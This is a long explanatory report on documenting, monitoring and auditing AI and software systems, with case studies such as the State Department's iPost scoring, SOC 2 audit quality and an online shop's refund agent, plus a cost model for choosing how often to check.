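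A *bill of materials* is more useful for security because it lists a system's components, so a company can check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. Some tools create and sign the list during a model's training and include digital fingerprints, which can reveal later changes to the listed items. The shop cannot check its refund agent's model this way, because it never receives the weights. It can list only the model name that the provider returns.

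A *safety case* breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The shop might argue that its agent can't lose more than $10,000 a day because the payment system enforces a daily cap and the agent has no other way to give money away. If a developer then lets the agent issue store credit, the second claim becomes false, but the nightly test of the cap still passes. Someone therefore has to reread the argument whenever the agent gains a tool. British law applies a similar principle to offshore oil and gas installations. Operators must review their safety cases at least every five years, and a material change takes effect only after the regulator accepts it.

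The AI Act's documentation duty for high-risk systems starts at the same time as the other high-risk rules, which is December 2027 for the listed uses. The provider must write the documentation before selling the system, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. It must cover cybersecurity measures and changes over the system's life. The Act does not set an interval for updates, and most providers of systems for listed uses will assess their own compliance, so outdated documentation could go unnoticed until an authority asks for it. A substantial modification requires a new compliance assessment.

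The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more demanding trigger for updates. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter gives the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers, normally by the time of release. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when nothing has changed. An outside body therefore receives the report without having to ask, but the public may see only a summary.

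### How complete and current are published records?

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an OWASP tool that scores completeness out of 100. The average score was 54, and none was above 69.

The score of 54 is inflated because every model got 20 points for required fields, such as the file's format and serial number, which contain no information about the model. Fields that depend on the model card, such as limitations and ethical considerations, were only about 20% complete on average. About 73% of the files listed a licence and 39% listed a dataset, but only 211 files had a description with substantive content. The tool may have caused some of these gaps, since nearly every model got exactly 40% for metadata,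 whatever its publisher had written.

Larger developers seem to document their models better. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to judge the public documentation of 50 AI models and took the majority view. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The scoring gave extra weight to safety, and the largest gap was in information about deceptive behaviour. However, the judges saw only what a web search found, so some of the information counted as missing may exist in other documents.

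Documentation also gets shorter when people adapt one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that adapted models' cards were on average about half as long as the originals' and showed more signs of automatic generation. A short card may be enough if it links to the original and explains what changed, so length alone is weak evidence of poor quality.

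These studies measure how much the documentation covers, which is easier to measure than whether it is still true. Mamirov and colleagues state that major changes to a model rarely lead to new documentation, but scores from a single date cannot confirm this. Records of hosted models provide more direct evidence. Facchini found that providers give dates for retiring a model or redirecting its users, but not for changes to how they run a model that keeps its name. A customer could therefore read every notice without learning when the model's behaviour changed.

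Customers can use the scorecard in *Silent Updates* (2026) to question a provider before relying on its records. They can ask whether it lets them pin an exact version, whether its changelog covers changes in behaviour (including what the model refuses to do) or only new models, and whether it notifies developers of changes.

### What people still have to write

Software can keep an up-to-date list of the refund agent's details, such as its tools, permissions, model name and spending limits, and can record test results and who changed a setting. But it cannot infer from the payment system why the managers consider a daily loss of $10,000 acceptable, or why the shop made an exception to a catalogue's rule on human approval. Someone has to write down those reasons, along with the agent's purpose and the risks that remain.

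A language model could draft this text from emails and meeting notes. The person who accepts the risk would still have to read the draft and agree with it, because recording a plausible reason that nobody held is worse than leaving the field blank.

Automatic updates can hide how old the human-written parts of a package are. FedRAMP expects 20x providers to update their packages automatically and does not require anyone to reread all the material each time. A package could therefore meet the two-week rule while its explanation of an accepted risk is three years old. FedRAMP holds the provider accountable for the accuracy of everything in the package, including material from outside tools, but an agency cannot tell from the package's latest date when someone last reconsidered such an explanation.

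The shop can reduce this problem by storing each reason with the facts it depends on. If the managers accepted the risk when the daily cap was $10,000, a script can compare that figure with the live cap every night. When the cap rises to $20,000, the script marks the reason as out of date and notifies its owner to confirm or rewrite it. A script can't detect some changes, such as the shop's finances getting worse, so each reason also needs a review date.

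### How living records fail

A record can be up to date and still be wrong. Suppose the nightly script reads the refund limit from a settings file, but the payment system has stopped using that file. The record will show $1,000 and today's date even if the real limit is $5,000. FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to use automation to keep the human-readable and JSON versions consistent, but here both versions would repeat the same error. The shop should store the date it last tested the control separately from the date it last read the setting, so that nobody mistakes a recent reading for a recent test.

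Constant updating can also erase the record of earlier settings. If a customer disputes a refund from March, a page that shows only July's settings is little help. FedRAMP requires providers to keep a snapshot of their records with each quarterly report for as long as the certification lasts. Someone could still raise a limit in April and lower it in May without either change appearing in a snapshot. Class C providers on 20x must also include up to a year of daily results for each Key Security Indicator, where they have them. Class B providers had a lighter requirement that covered only summaries, which FedRAMP downgraded to a recommendation in October 2026.

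AI systems need a fuller history than most software. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) represents a system's configuration as six parts: code, data, the definitions that transform the data, the model, the prompts and the computing environment. To reproduce past behaviour, an organisation needs the original version of all six. The shop can save its prompts and code but not a hosted model. Once the provider retires the model, the shop can no longer rerun a disputed conversation, so it should keep the original messages, tool calls and results for as long as customers can bring a claim.

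Detailed records can also help attackers. FedRAMP tells providers to include enough for an agency to judge the risk but leave out specifics that would help someone break in. For example, a provider can state that it keeps backup login credentials in a fire-resistant safe with limited access, without naming the safe's model or the office it is in. FedRAMP also expects providers to plan for the records to leak. The shop could tell customers that it screens refund claims for fraud but give the exact rules only to its assessor, since a gang that knew which claims trigger a review could stay just below the threshold.

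## What do independent audits find that automated checks miss?

Independent auditors can find controls that have become formalities, systems missing from a company's records, and risks that nobody thought to test. Automated checks tend to miss these problems because they measure only what their designers chose to measure. But audits can be shallow, because the company being audited usually pays the auditors and decides how much they see.

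### A review that nobody reads

Many companies ask managers to check every three months who can use each system, so that people who change jobs lose access they no longer need. Compliance software reminds the manager and records the approval as evidence. In Help Net Security's *Spotless compliance evidence can still hide a broken control*, Marc Rubbinaccio describes reviews in which the same person repeatedly clicks "approved" without opening the list of users. A script that checks whether each review happened on time will pass them all.

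Rubbinaccio says the auditor almost always discovers this before the customer does, usually by asking about the review or spotting a mistake in the evidence. He works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software, and gives no figures on how common the problem is. His account is still plausible, partly because it describes a failure that his own company's reminders do not prevent.

Once a company knows about the problem, it can automate a better check. For example, it could add a fake account for a former employee to the list and see whether the manager removes it. Recording whether she opened the list would be weaker evidence, because she could still approve it without reading it.

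### Risks that nobody thought to test

Suppose the online shop's nightly tests confirm that its refund agent keeps to the spending limits and refunds customers only for their own orders. An auditor picks 20 refunds at random and checks whether each item reached the warehouse. Three never did, but the agent paid the refunds anyway because the shop's software marks a parcel as returned as soon as the customer prints a label. The tests passed because each refund went to the right customer for the right amount.

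The sample is too small to measure the loss, because the true share of missing items could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. It still shows that the shop needs another test, such as a script that compares refunds each night with the parcels that warehouse staff have scanned. Unlike the auditor, the script could check every refund.

The company being assessed usually writes and runs the automated checks itself. Even without meaning to deceive anyone, it can choose easy tests, set generous pass marks or leave out an awkward system. An outside auditor who reads the tests' code and looks for what they leave out can correct for some of this.

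### The State Department's risk scores

The US State Department was one of the first federal agencies to monitor its computers continuously. Its iPost system collected data from tens of thousands of Windows computers around the world, added risk points for each weakness, and graded every site from A to F.

GAO's *Information Security* (2011) found that iPost had improved the department's security. Staff could see new weaknesses within days or weeks, while the same network was formally assessed every three years. Of 40 officials who answered GAO's survey, 34 found iPost very or moderately helpful for identifying vulnerabilities, and 31 looked at it at least once a week.

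But iPost left out firewalls, databases and about 5,000 routers and switches, any of which could give an attacker a route to the Windows computers. The department had chosen ten things to score because data on them were readily available, and they did not include physical security, staff vetting or emergency plans.

iPost also missed many of the computers it was supposed to cover. Each one was due for a vulnerability scan every seven days. GAO looked at 120 weekly scans across 15 sites in the summer of 2010:

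- 7% of the scans checked every Windows computer at the site.
- 54% checked between 80% and 99% of them.
- 28% checked fewer than 40%.

Ten of the 15 sites had at least one week in which the scan reached no computers, sometimes because someone had switched a computer off. At six sites, iPost penalised computers for missing scans that had taken place, because uploads were slow.

Different iPost reports gave totals ranging from about 84,000 to 121,000 computers. If the higher figure was right, a report that all 84,000 had passed would have left out about 37,000 others. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the monitoring tool's list with an independent source, such as purchase records.

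### When a score becomes a target

The grades motivated the department's staff, as intended. Administrators fixed the weaknesses with the most points first, so the points had to reflect the real danger. The table gives some of the scoring rules from August 2010.

| Weakness | Points |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability of the most dangerous kind | 10 |
| An out-of-date anti-virus file | 6 a day, after six days' grace |
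| A user's password more than 60 days old | 1 for each extra day |
| A user account with no record of its last password change | 200 |
| A computer with no vulnerability scan for 15 days | 5, then 1 more every week |

Under these rules, a password 11 days past its limit added more to a site's score than the most dangerous kind of vulnerability. One account with a missing date counted for as much as 20 such vulnerabilities. An administrator who wanted a better grade had reason to fix the passwords first, even if that left vulnerabilities open to attackers. The department could not show GAO how far it had considered threats, likelihood and impact when it set the points, and officials acknowledged that they had not fully considered them.

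Missing scans could also improve a computer's score. Suppose a computer had three vulnerabilities in the most dangerous category, worth 30 points. If it kept missing scans, iPost would eventually delete the old results and replace them with a penalty for not reporting, which started at five points and took about 25 more weeks to reach 30. An administrator could get this lower score by leaving the computer switched off on scanning days. GAO does not report that anyone exploited this, and other parts of the score might still have revealed the problem.

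Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the way a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. An iPost score could also fall for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour. The department curved scores when a new scanning tool rated weaknesses differently from the old one, and it moved points from one office to another when local staff could not fix a fault. GAO warned managers that a lower score did not necessarily mean less risk.

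Nobody had thoroughly checked the scoring software either. The department had no written test plan for iPost and no documented test that its scripts followed the stated rules. Three department sources gave different ranges for the points a computer could receive for one wrong security setting: 0.43 to 0.9, 0.862 to 4.31, and 0.006 to 0.8.

The department's chief financial officer disputed some of the criticism, replying that securing every area was "impossible and impracticable" and that iPost was meant to set priorities, according to Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011). That is a fair defence of starting with Windows computers, which made up most of the devices on the network, but a poor one of unreliable data about them. The department's security chief told outsiders that iPost was not intended to replace all formal assessment, and GAO agreed.

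### The same problem nine years later

The Department of Homeland Security drew partly on iPost when it designed a model for monitoring federal agencies. It then launched a much larger programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), which supplies agencies with monitoring tools and sends the results to agency and government-wide dashboards.

In 2020 GAO reviewed how the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration were using CDM. All three said it had made them more aware of what was on their networks, but none had effectively met all the programme's key requirements. The tools did not give an accurate count of the agencies' hardware, partly because the contractors who installed them had not always given each device a unique identifier.

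The error resembles the one at the State Department. A monitoring tool cannot easily reveal that its list of computers is wrong, because it reports only on the computers on that list. Three agencies cannot represent the whole government, however, and GAO's findings from 2020 do not describe CDM today.

### When alerts outrun staff

Software can also find a problem without anyone acting on it. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. The company's security software had raised several alerts, but Target appears not to have responded, according to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate staff. Target had also passed its payment card assessment that September, but neither the audit nor the monitoring prevented the theft.

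Staff ignore alerts partly because so many are false alarms. Suppose the online shop's agent has 5,000 conversations a day, two of which are real attacks. A monitor catches both attacks but also flags 1% of the innocent conversations, producing about 52 alerts a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, an employee would spend more than eight hours a day on them, mostly finding nothing. She will probably start closing alerts without reading them, much like the manager who approves the access list.

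Fewer alerts would help only if someone were required to respond to each one. iPost did not name anyone responsible for fixing each site's weaknesses, and the State Department rejected GAO's advice to add names. The department was supposed to send warning letters to sites with three months of low grades. Between April 2009 and March 2010, it sent letters to 62 of 483 sites, but missed six others that should have received one and failed to send repeat warnings to 33. An auditor can find this kind of failure by picking a few old alerts and asking who dealt with them.

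### How audits go wrong

A supplier often buys a SOC 2 audit because a customer demands the report, and the supplier may want it quickly and without bad news. Dozens of software vendors promise to help, some within weeks or hours. Most cannot sign a report because they are not accounting firms, so some refer clients to networks of small firms that can. An auditor who depends on these referrals has a reason to finish fast and avoid upsetting the client.

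In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, experienced auditors warn that a few examiners may be signing large numbers of reports. One says some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Rushed auditors may also take a client's word for things they should test. The auditors quoted compete with the cheaper firms they criticize, but they acknowledge that software saves time by collecting evidence directly from a client's systems.

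US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants check the quality of their work. In May 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm seems to work too fast, its reviewers may compare about five audits. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same in each because the firm did not consider its clients' different risks, the reviewers should conclude that the audits do not meet professional standards.

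A dispute over Delve, which sells compliance software, concerns the same kind of referral network. In 2026 an anonymous former client accused it of producing fake compliance reports and using unqualified auditors. In *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported the accusations without confirming them. Delve denies them. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports, and that reports resemble one another because clients adopt standard sets of controls.

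The accusations against Delve are anonymous and disputed, so they are not good evidence about auditing. The company's own admissions are more useful. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, writes that the company "fell short" of its own standard as it grew and is removing from its network audit firms that do not meet its requirements. A customer who found an auditor through such a network would have had trouble judging the auditor's quality.

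A sound audit can still cover too little, for example by leaving out the service a customer uses. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to ask what the auditors examined, when they tested it, what has changed since and whether they had any conflicts of interest. It also suggests being curious when an auditor reports no incidents across hundreds of clients.

Access is a bigger problem at companies that develop the most capable AI models. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments of these companies rely on public information and products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. An assessor who wants to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked to.

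There are also too few people who can do this work. Auditing an AI developer requires expertise in AI testing, safety, ordinary security and governance, and one firm may not have all of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms work together or hire specialists. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They propose a new non-profit body to check auditors' work, and they call for urgent research on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but most of these proposals would also restrict such organisations.

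### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

The evidence is mixed, and none of it shows how well certificates for AI systems work. In 2015 Verizon reported that, in ten years of investigating payment card breaches, it had not found one victim that was fully compliant with the card industry's standard when it was breached. Some companies do stay compliant after they pass an assessment, so if compliance made no difference, a few of the victims should have been compliant.

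However, investigators who know where the thieves got in can usually find a requirement that the company failed to meet. Companies that thieves did not attack were never inspected as closely. Verizon's finding also concerns compliance on the day of the breach. Target had recently passed an assessment, which evidently did not protect it.

The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers a few basic measures, such as installing updates and limiting administrators' access. Organisations that seek a certificate probably take security more seriously to begin with, so the controls may not explain the whole difference. The figure is also weak evidence about independent testing, because the basic certificate relies on a questionnaire that the organisation fills in itself. Only the higher "Plus" certificate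 requires a hands-on test.

Kwon and Johnson (2018) made a fairer comparison in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* by matching US hospitals that had declared they met federal standards for electronic records with similar hospitals that had not, and comparing how breaches changed over time. Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Their staff caused more accidental breaches in the short term and fewer later. Kwon and Johnson found no link between the declaration and deliberate breaches by staff.

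The study suggests that preparing for a certificate can improve security, though the benefits depend on the threat. Accidents may have risen early on because hospitals became better at noticing them. The hospitals declared their own compliance, so the study cannot show how much an independent auditor would have added.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose rate an audit of an AI developer, not the developer's security. A company with excellent security might undergo only a shallow audit, and a thorough audit might reveal that a company's security is terrible. The examples in the table illustrate what the levels would mean in practice.

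| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about one system | A safeguard that fails when they test it | A risky model that the company uses internally and does not mention |
| 2 | More confidential records, with less reliance on the company's statements | Staff ignoring the company's security policy, or a different model in use from the one tested | Carefully falsified records |
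| 3 | Few assumptions, and evidence from across the whole company | A later change that makes the audit's conclusion invalid | An elaborate deception |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | A secret training run | A dangerous ability that the company does not know about either |

Level 1 corresponds to current best practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of highly capable AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The move to Level 2 matters because many risks arise from how a company works. For example, even thorough testing of a public chatbot cannot reveal that too many employees can copy its weights.

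According to the paper, Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, auditors have to establish that a company is hiding nothing, which is much harder than inspecting what it shows them. A developer could present one well-guarded model and train another in an undisclosed data centre. Auditors would need a reliable way to account for how the company uses its computers.

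Giving auditors such deep access would create a security risk, because an attacker could target them. A few auditors could review some information at the company under strict confidentiality agreements. Other information may be too sensitive even for that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could analyse or summarise it without revealing the details, but the auditors would then need a reason to trust the tools. The paper recommends trial audits to develop these methods before anyone depends on them.

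### What rules require

No major set of rules relies on automatic monitoring alone. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a yearly independent assessment of every service in Classes B, C and D, even on the 20x route, which uses frequent automatic tests. This assessment must include all the Key Security Indicators. For Class A, a yearly FedRAMP assessment is optional. On the older route, assessors examine a set list of controls every year and must cover all the others at least once every three years.

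If a provider uses a firewall to block certain traffic, the assessor must check the settings and then confirm that the firewall actually blocks that traffic. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including their code where appropriate, rather than rely on documents or screenshots. It also tells them to talk to the provider's experts, which could reveal, for example, that nobody reads an access review, and to do their own research to test what they hear.

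Assessors may advise the companies they assess, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. The exception is hard to apply because an assessor who suggests a better test may be reluctant to criticise that test later.

California and New York require large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

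| Law | Main duties | Independent audit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Not required | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties to those in California and New York | Required every year | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
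| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Assess the system before sale, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents | Required only for some products and biometric systems | From December 2027 for listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

New York's shorter deadline gives officials more time to respond to an incident, but a developer has to notice an incident before it can report it. California's whistleblower protections could reveal problems that no monitoring tool would catch, such as managers telling staff to ignore a failed test. Neither state requires an outsider to check whether a developer follows its published framework. The audits in Illinois could fill that gap, though that will depend largely on what the auditors get to see.

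Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling it, showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must then collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

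Most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess themselves, run the monitoring, and decide whether a change is substantial, all without an independent auditor. Market surveillance authorities can investigate and overrule them.

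## What does each approach cost, and how often is a check worth making?

An outside assessment can cost from tens of thousands to several million dollars, while an automatic test may cost only a few dollars per run. But engineers have to build the automatic test first, and someone has to respond when it fails. The best interval between checks depends on what a check costs, how often faults appear and how much damage a fault does before anyone finds it.

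### What the published estimates include

Published cost estimates are hard to compare because they include different things. In *Cloud Security*, GAO collected figures from 2020 to 2022 on FedRAMP approvals. For US defence contractors, CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports the Pentagon's estimate in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) gives a much higher one.

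Early cost figures for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act come from the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* and from CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS, a think tank, led the study behind the Commission's assessment. Brundage and colleagues made loose estimates for audits of the leading AI developers.

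| What the money pays for | One-off cost | Yearly cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP approval on the older route, for a cloud provider | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Not given | GAO, from eight providers |
| The same approval, for the agency that sponsors it | Mostly $69,000 to $400,000 | Mostly left out | GAO, from five agencies |
| Outside assessment of a small defence contractor that already has the required controls | $102,000 | Not given | The Pentagon, reported by CSIS |
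| The same, including any missing controls | Up to $593,800 | Not given | SBA |
| Making one high-risk AI system comply with EU law, and verifying it | €9,000 to €14,500 | €5,000 to €8,000 | European Commission |
| A new quality management system for a provider of high-risk AI | €193,000 to €330,000 | €71,400 | CEPS |
| Audit of a leading AI developer at AI Assurance Level 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Not given | Brundage and colleagues |
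| The same at Level 2 | $1 million or more | Not given | Brundage and colleagues |
| The same at Level 3 or 4 | Not given | Several million dollars | Brundage and colleagues |

Reported FedRAMP costs vary partly because providers counted different expenses. One provider reported about $367,000, which covered only its outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million, which also covered its staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. GAO concluded that, without consistent data, the government could not tell whether it would meet its goal of making approvals cheaper. The figures predate the 20x route, so they cannot show whether its automatic tests save money.

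The EU figures differ mainly because the Commission's estimate left out the *quality management system*, a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Commission staff said that most companies making AI already have one and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). For those companies, the first year of compliance for one AI system would cost about €14,000 to €22,500. A start-up that has to create the procedures could pay €207,000 to €352,500, about 15 times as much, though it could reuse them for its next product.

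Some alarming cost totals came from misreading these estimates. The Center for Data Innovation calculated that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion, apparently by adding 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS, whose study produced the 17% figure, objected that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. Even for those systems, the full 17% applies only if a company doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

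More recent figures are higher, but they come from interested parties. SoftwareSeni's *Budgeting for EU AI Act Compliance*, a vendor's guide, allows €40,000 to €80,000 a year for monitoring after sale and €15,000 to €25,000 a year for updating documentation. The German AI Association, an industry body, puts yearly operating costs at €300,000, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article critical of the Act.

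Brundage and colleagues describe their figures as very uncertain. Automation could make audits of AI developers cheaper, but auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

### The burden on small firms

Small firms can pay more than large ones for the same check. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon expects a defence contractor's simplest self-assessment to cost a small firm nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

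These assessments are part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking that contractors protect government information. At its second level, contractors must meet 110 security requirements, and those with more sensitive information need an outside assessment every three years. The Pentagon expects this to cost a small firm $102,000, of which about $31,000 goes to the assessor. The rest is for the firm's own work, such as preparing evidence.

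The Pentagon leaves out the cost of the controls because contractors with such information have been required to have them since 2017. A firm that never installed them may need encryption, new login tools or a separate network, and people to run them. SBA's total therefore includes the cost of overdue security work as well as the cost of proving that a firm is secure. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told Congress in November he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes. That is about a third of SBA's figure, but still nearly $40,000 per employee.

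In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, mainly because of their effect on small firms. Contractors still have to assess themselves, and the government makes some spot checks. SBA estimates the cost at $388,600 for a firm that assesses itself, so the suspension may save such a firm only about a third of the total. The suspension also gives up the more reliable evidence that outside assessments provide. CSIS notes that when the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were violating the standards.

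SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants the scheme to focus less on point-in-time assessments. Continuous checks might not be cheaper for a five-person company, which would have to build or buy them and find someone to respond to the alerts.

Either method would cost less if less information needed protection. Lattie said the Pentagon's reform task force had similarly concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He and another witness also proposed shared online workspaces, where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own secure systems.

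### What continuous verification costs

Continuous verification shifts much of the spending from assessors to engineers. The following figures for the online shop are invented, but they show where the money goes:

- Set-up: an engineer spends 40 days building tests and connecting them to the shop's systems. At $800 a day, that costs $32,000.
- Upkeep: the engineer spends two days a month keeping the tests working as the refund agent changes, which costs $19,200 a year.
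- Nightly runs: 100 simulated attacks use $10 of computing, and an employee paid $40 an hour spends an hour on the six alerts that follow. That makes $50 a night, or $18,250 a year.

The shop would pay about $144,000 for the tests over three years. Suppose an outside audit costs $40,000, with $24,000 for the auditor and $16,000 for staff time. Over the same three years, yearly audits would cost $120,000, less than the tests, and quarterly audits would cost $480,000.

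False alarms could erase the cost advantage over quarterly audits. If the shop had to answer 52 alerts a day at ten minutes each, continuous verification would cost about $480,000 over three years, the same as quarterly audits. A company should therefore ask how many alerts a monitoring tool will produce, as well as what the licence costs, before buying it.

### What an undetected fault costs

A fault can be expensive even if no attacker exploits it. On 3 November 2026, the US Department of Justice announced a $13 million settlement with two defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The department had accused them of lacking required controls and security plans and of submitting inaccurate assessments, but did not allege a breach, according to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). At the Pentagon's price, $13 million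 would pay for more than 120 outside assessments.

Few companies face such a claim in a given year, so a company should multiply the possible loss by its likelihood. If an inaccurate security record had a 1% chance each year of leading to a $13 million settlement, the expected cost would be $130,000 a year. The company would then add the expected cost of thefts, repairs and lost customers.

### The best interval between checks

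Suppose a check costs *c* and the shop runs one every *T* years. Faults appear at random, on average λ a year, and each costs the shop *h* a year until a check finds it.

The checks cost *c*/*T* a year. A fault lasts for half an interval on average before the next check, so faults cost λ*hT*/2 a year. Together:

Yearly cost = *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

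−*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2 = 0, so *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*)

At this interval, the shop spends exactly as much on checks as it loses to faults. The table assumes four faults a year. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Loss from each undetected fault | Cost of one check | Best interval | Yearly cost of checks and faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 a year | $40,000 (an audit) | 73 days | $400,000 |
| $5,000 a year | $40,000 (an audit) | 2 years | $40,000 |
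| $500,000 a year | $50 (an automatic check) | 2.6 days | $14,000 |
| $5,000 a year | $50 (an automatic check) | 26 days | $1,400 |

A system in a higher tier usually has a larger *h*, which is a reason to check it more often. But the cost of the check matters just as much, so a hospital might test its canteen chatbot more often than its drug-dosing model because the chatbot is cheaper to test.

Because the formula takes a square root, moderate errors in *h* raise the yearly cost only slightly. If the shop overestimates *h* by a factor of four, it will check twice as often as it should, and its yearly cost will be 25% above the minimum. Very large errors are still expensive. If the shop audits every two years because it expects a loss of $5,000, but the true figure is $500,000, it will pay about $2 million a year instead of $400,000.

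An expensive check may not be worth making if the system will not last long. With losses of $5,000 per fault, a single $40,000 audit halfway through the agent's life pays for itself only if the agent lasts at least 2.8 years.

The formula can also show what value of λ*h* an existing interval implies. In *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department of Defense rejected a request to make certification last ten years instead of three, because threats keep changing. At $102,000 per assessment, three years is the best interval only if λ*h* is about $23,000, for example if one new fault appears each year and costs $23,000 for each year it goes unnoticed.

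This seems low for a firm that holds weapons designs, which suggests that some contractors need more frequent checks. A contractor is unlikely to volunteer for them, because it pays for the assessment while the government bears much of the loss from a theft.

### Where the formula goes wrong

If each audit has an independent 50% chance of finding a given fault, faults last three times as long on average as they would with audits that miss nothing. With losses of $500,000 per fault, the best interval between audits falls from 73 days to 42, and the yearly cost rises from $400,000 to about $693,000. More frequent audits will not help find a kind of fault that auditors miss every time.

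A fault also keeps costing money after it is found, until it is repaired. If each repair takes 30 days, the four faults cost another $164,000 a year, however often the shop checks. That is more than ten times the $14,000 combined cost of checking every 2.6 days and of faults going undetected between checks. A shop with cheap automatic checks would therefore gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent checks.

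The formula also assumes that losses build up steadily. A thief who copies a model's weights can do all the damage in one afternoon, and a check the next morning cannot undo it. Controls that prevent or limit the loss are more useful in such cases. For example, the refund agent's daily cap of $10,000 limits its payouts to $3.65 million a year, even if the agent malfunctions.

Finally, attackers can time their attacks to avoid scheduled audits. Suppose auditors come every 73 days and an attacker who knows the dates needs 30 days. She can start the day after one audit and finish well before the next. If the audits instead came at random times, still 73 days apart on average, the chance of at least one during her attack would be 1 − e^(−30/73), or about 34%. Surprise checks are harder to arrange with an outside auditor, but a script can easily run at random times.

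### Separate intervals for scripts and audits

The $50 check looks far better than the audit in the table only because the calculation assumes that both find every fault. Suppose scripts can find three of the four faults that appear each year. The fourth needs a deep audit, like the refunds for parcels that never reached the warehouse. Each group of faults then has its own λ and its own best interval. With losses of $500,000 a year per undetected fault, the results are:

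| Plan | Best interval | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts alone | 3 days | $762,000 over the first three years, and rising |
| Audits alone | 73 days | $400,000 |
| Both | 3 days for scripts, 146 days for audits | $212,000 |

Scripts alone are the most expensive plan because the faults they cannot detect keep accumulating. The combined plan needs half as many audits because the scripts leave one fault in four for the auditors to find. Building and maintaining the scripts would add about $30,000 a year over three years, which does not change how the plans rank by cost.

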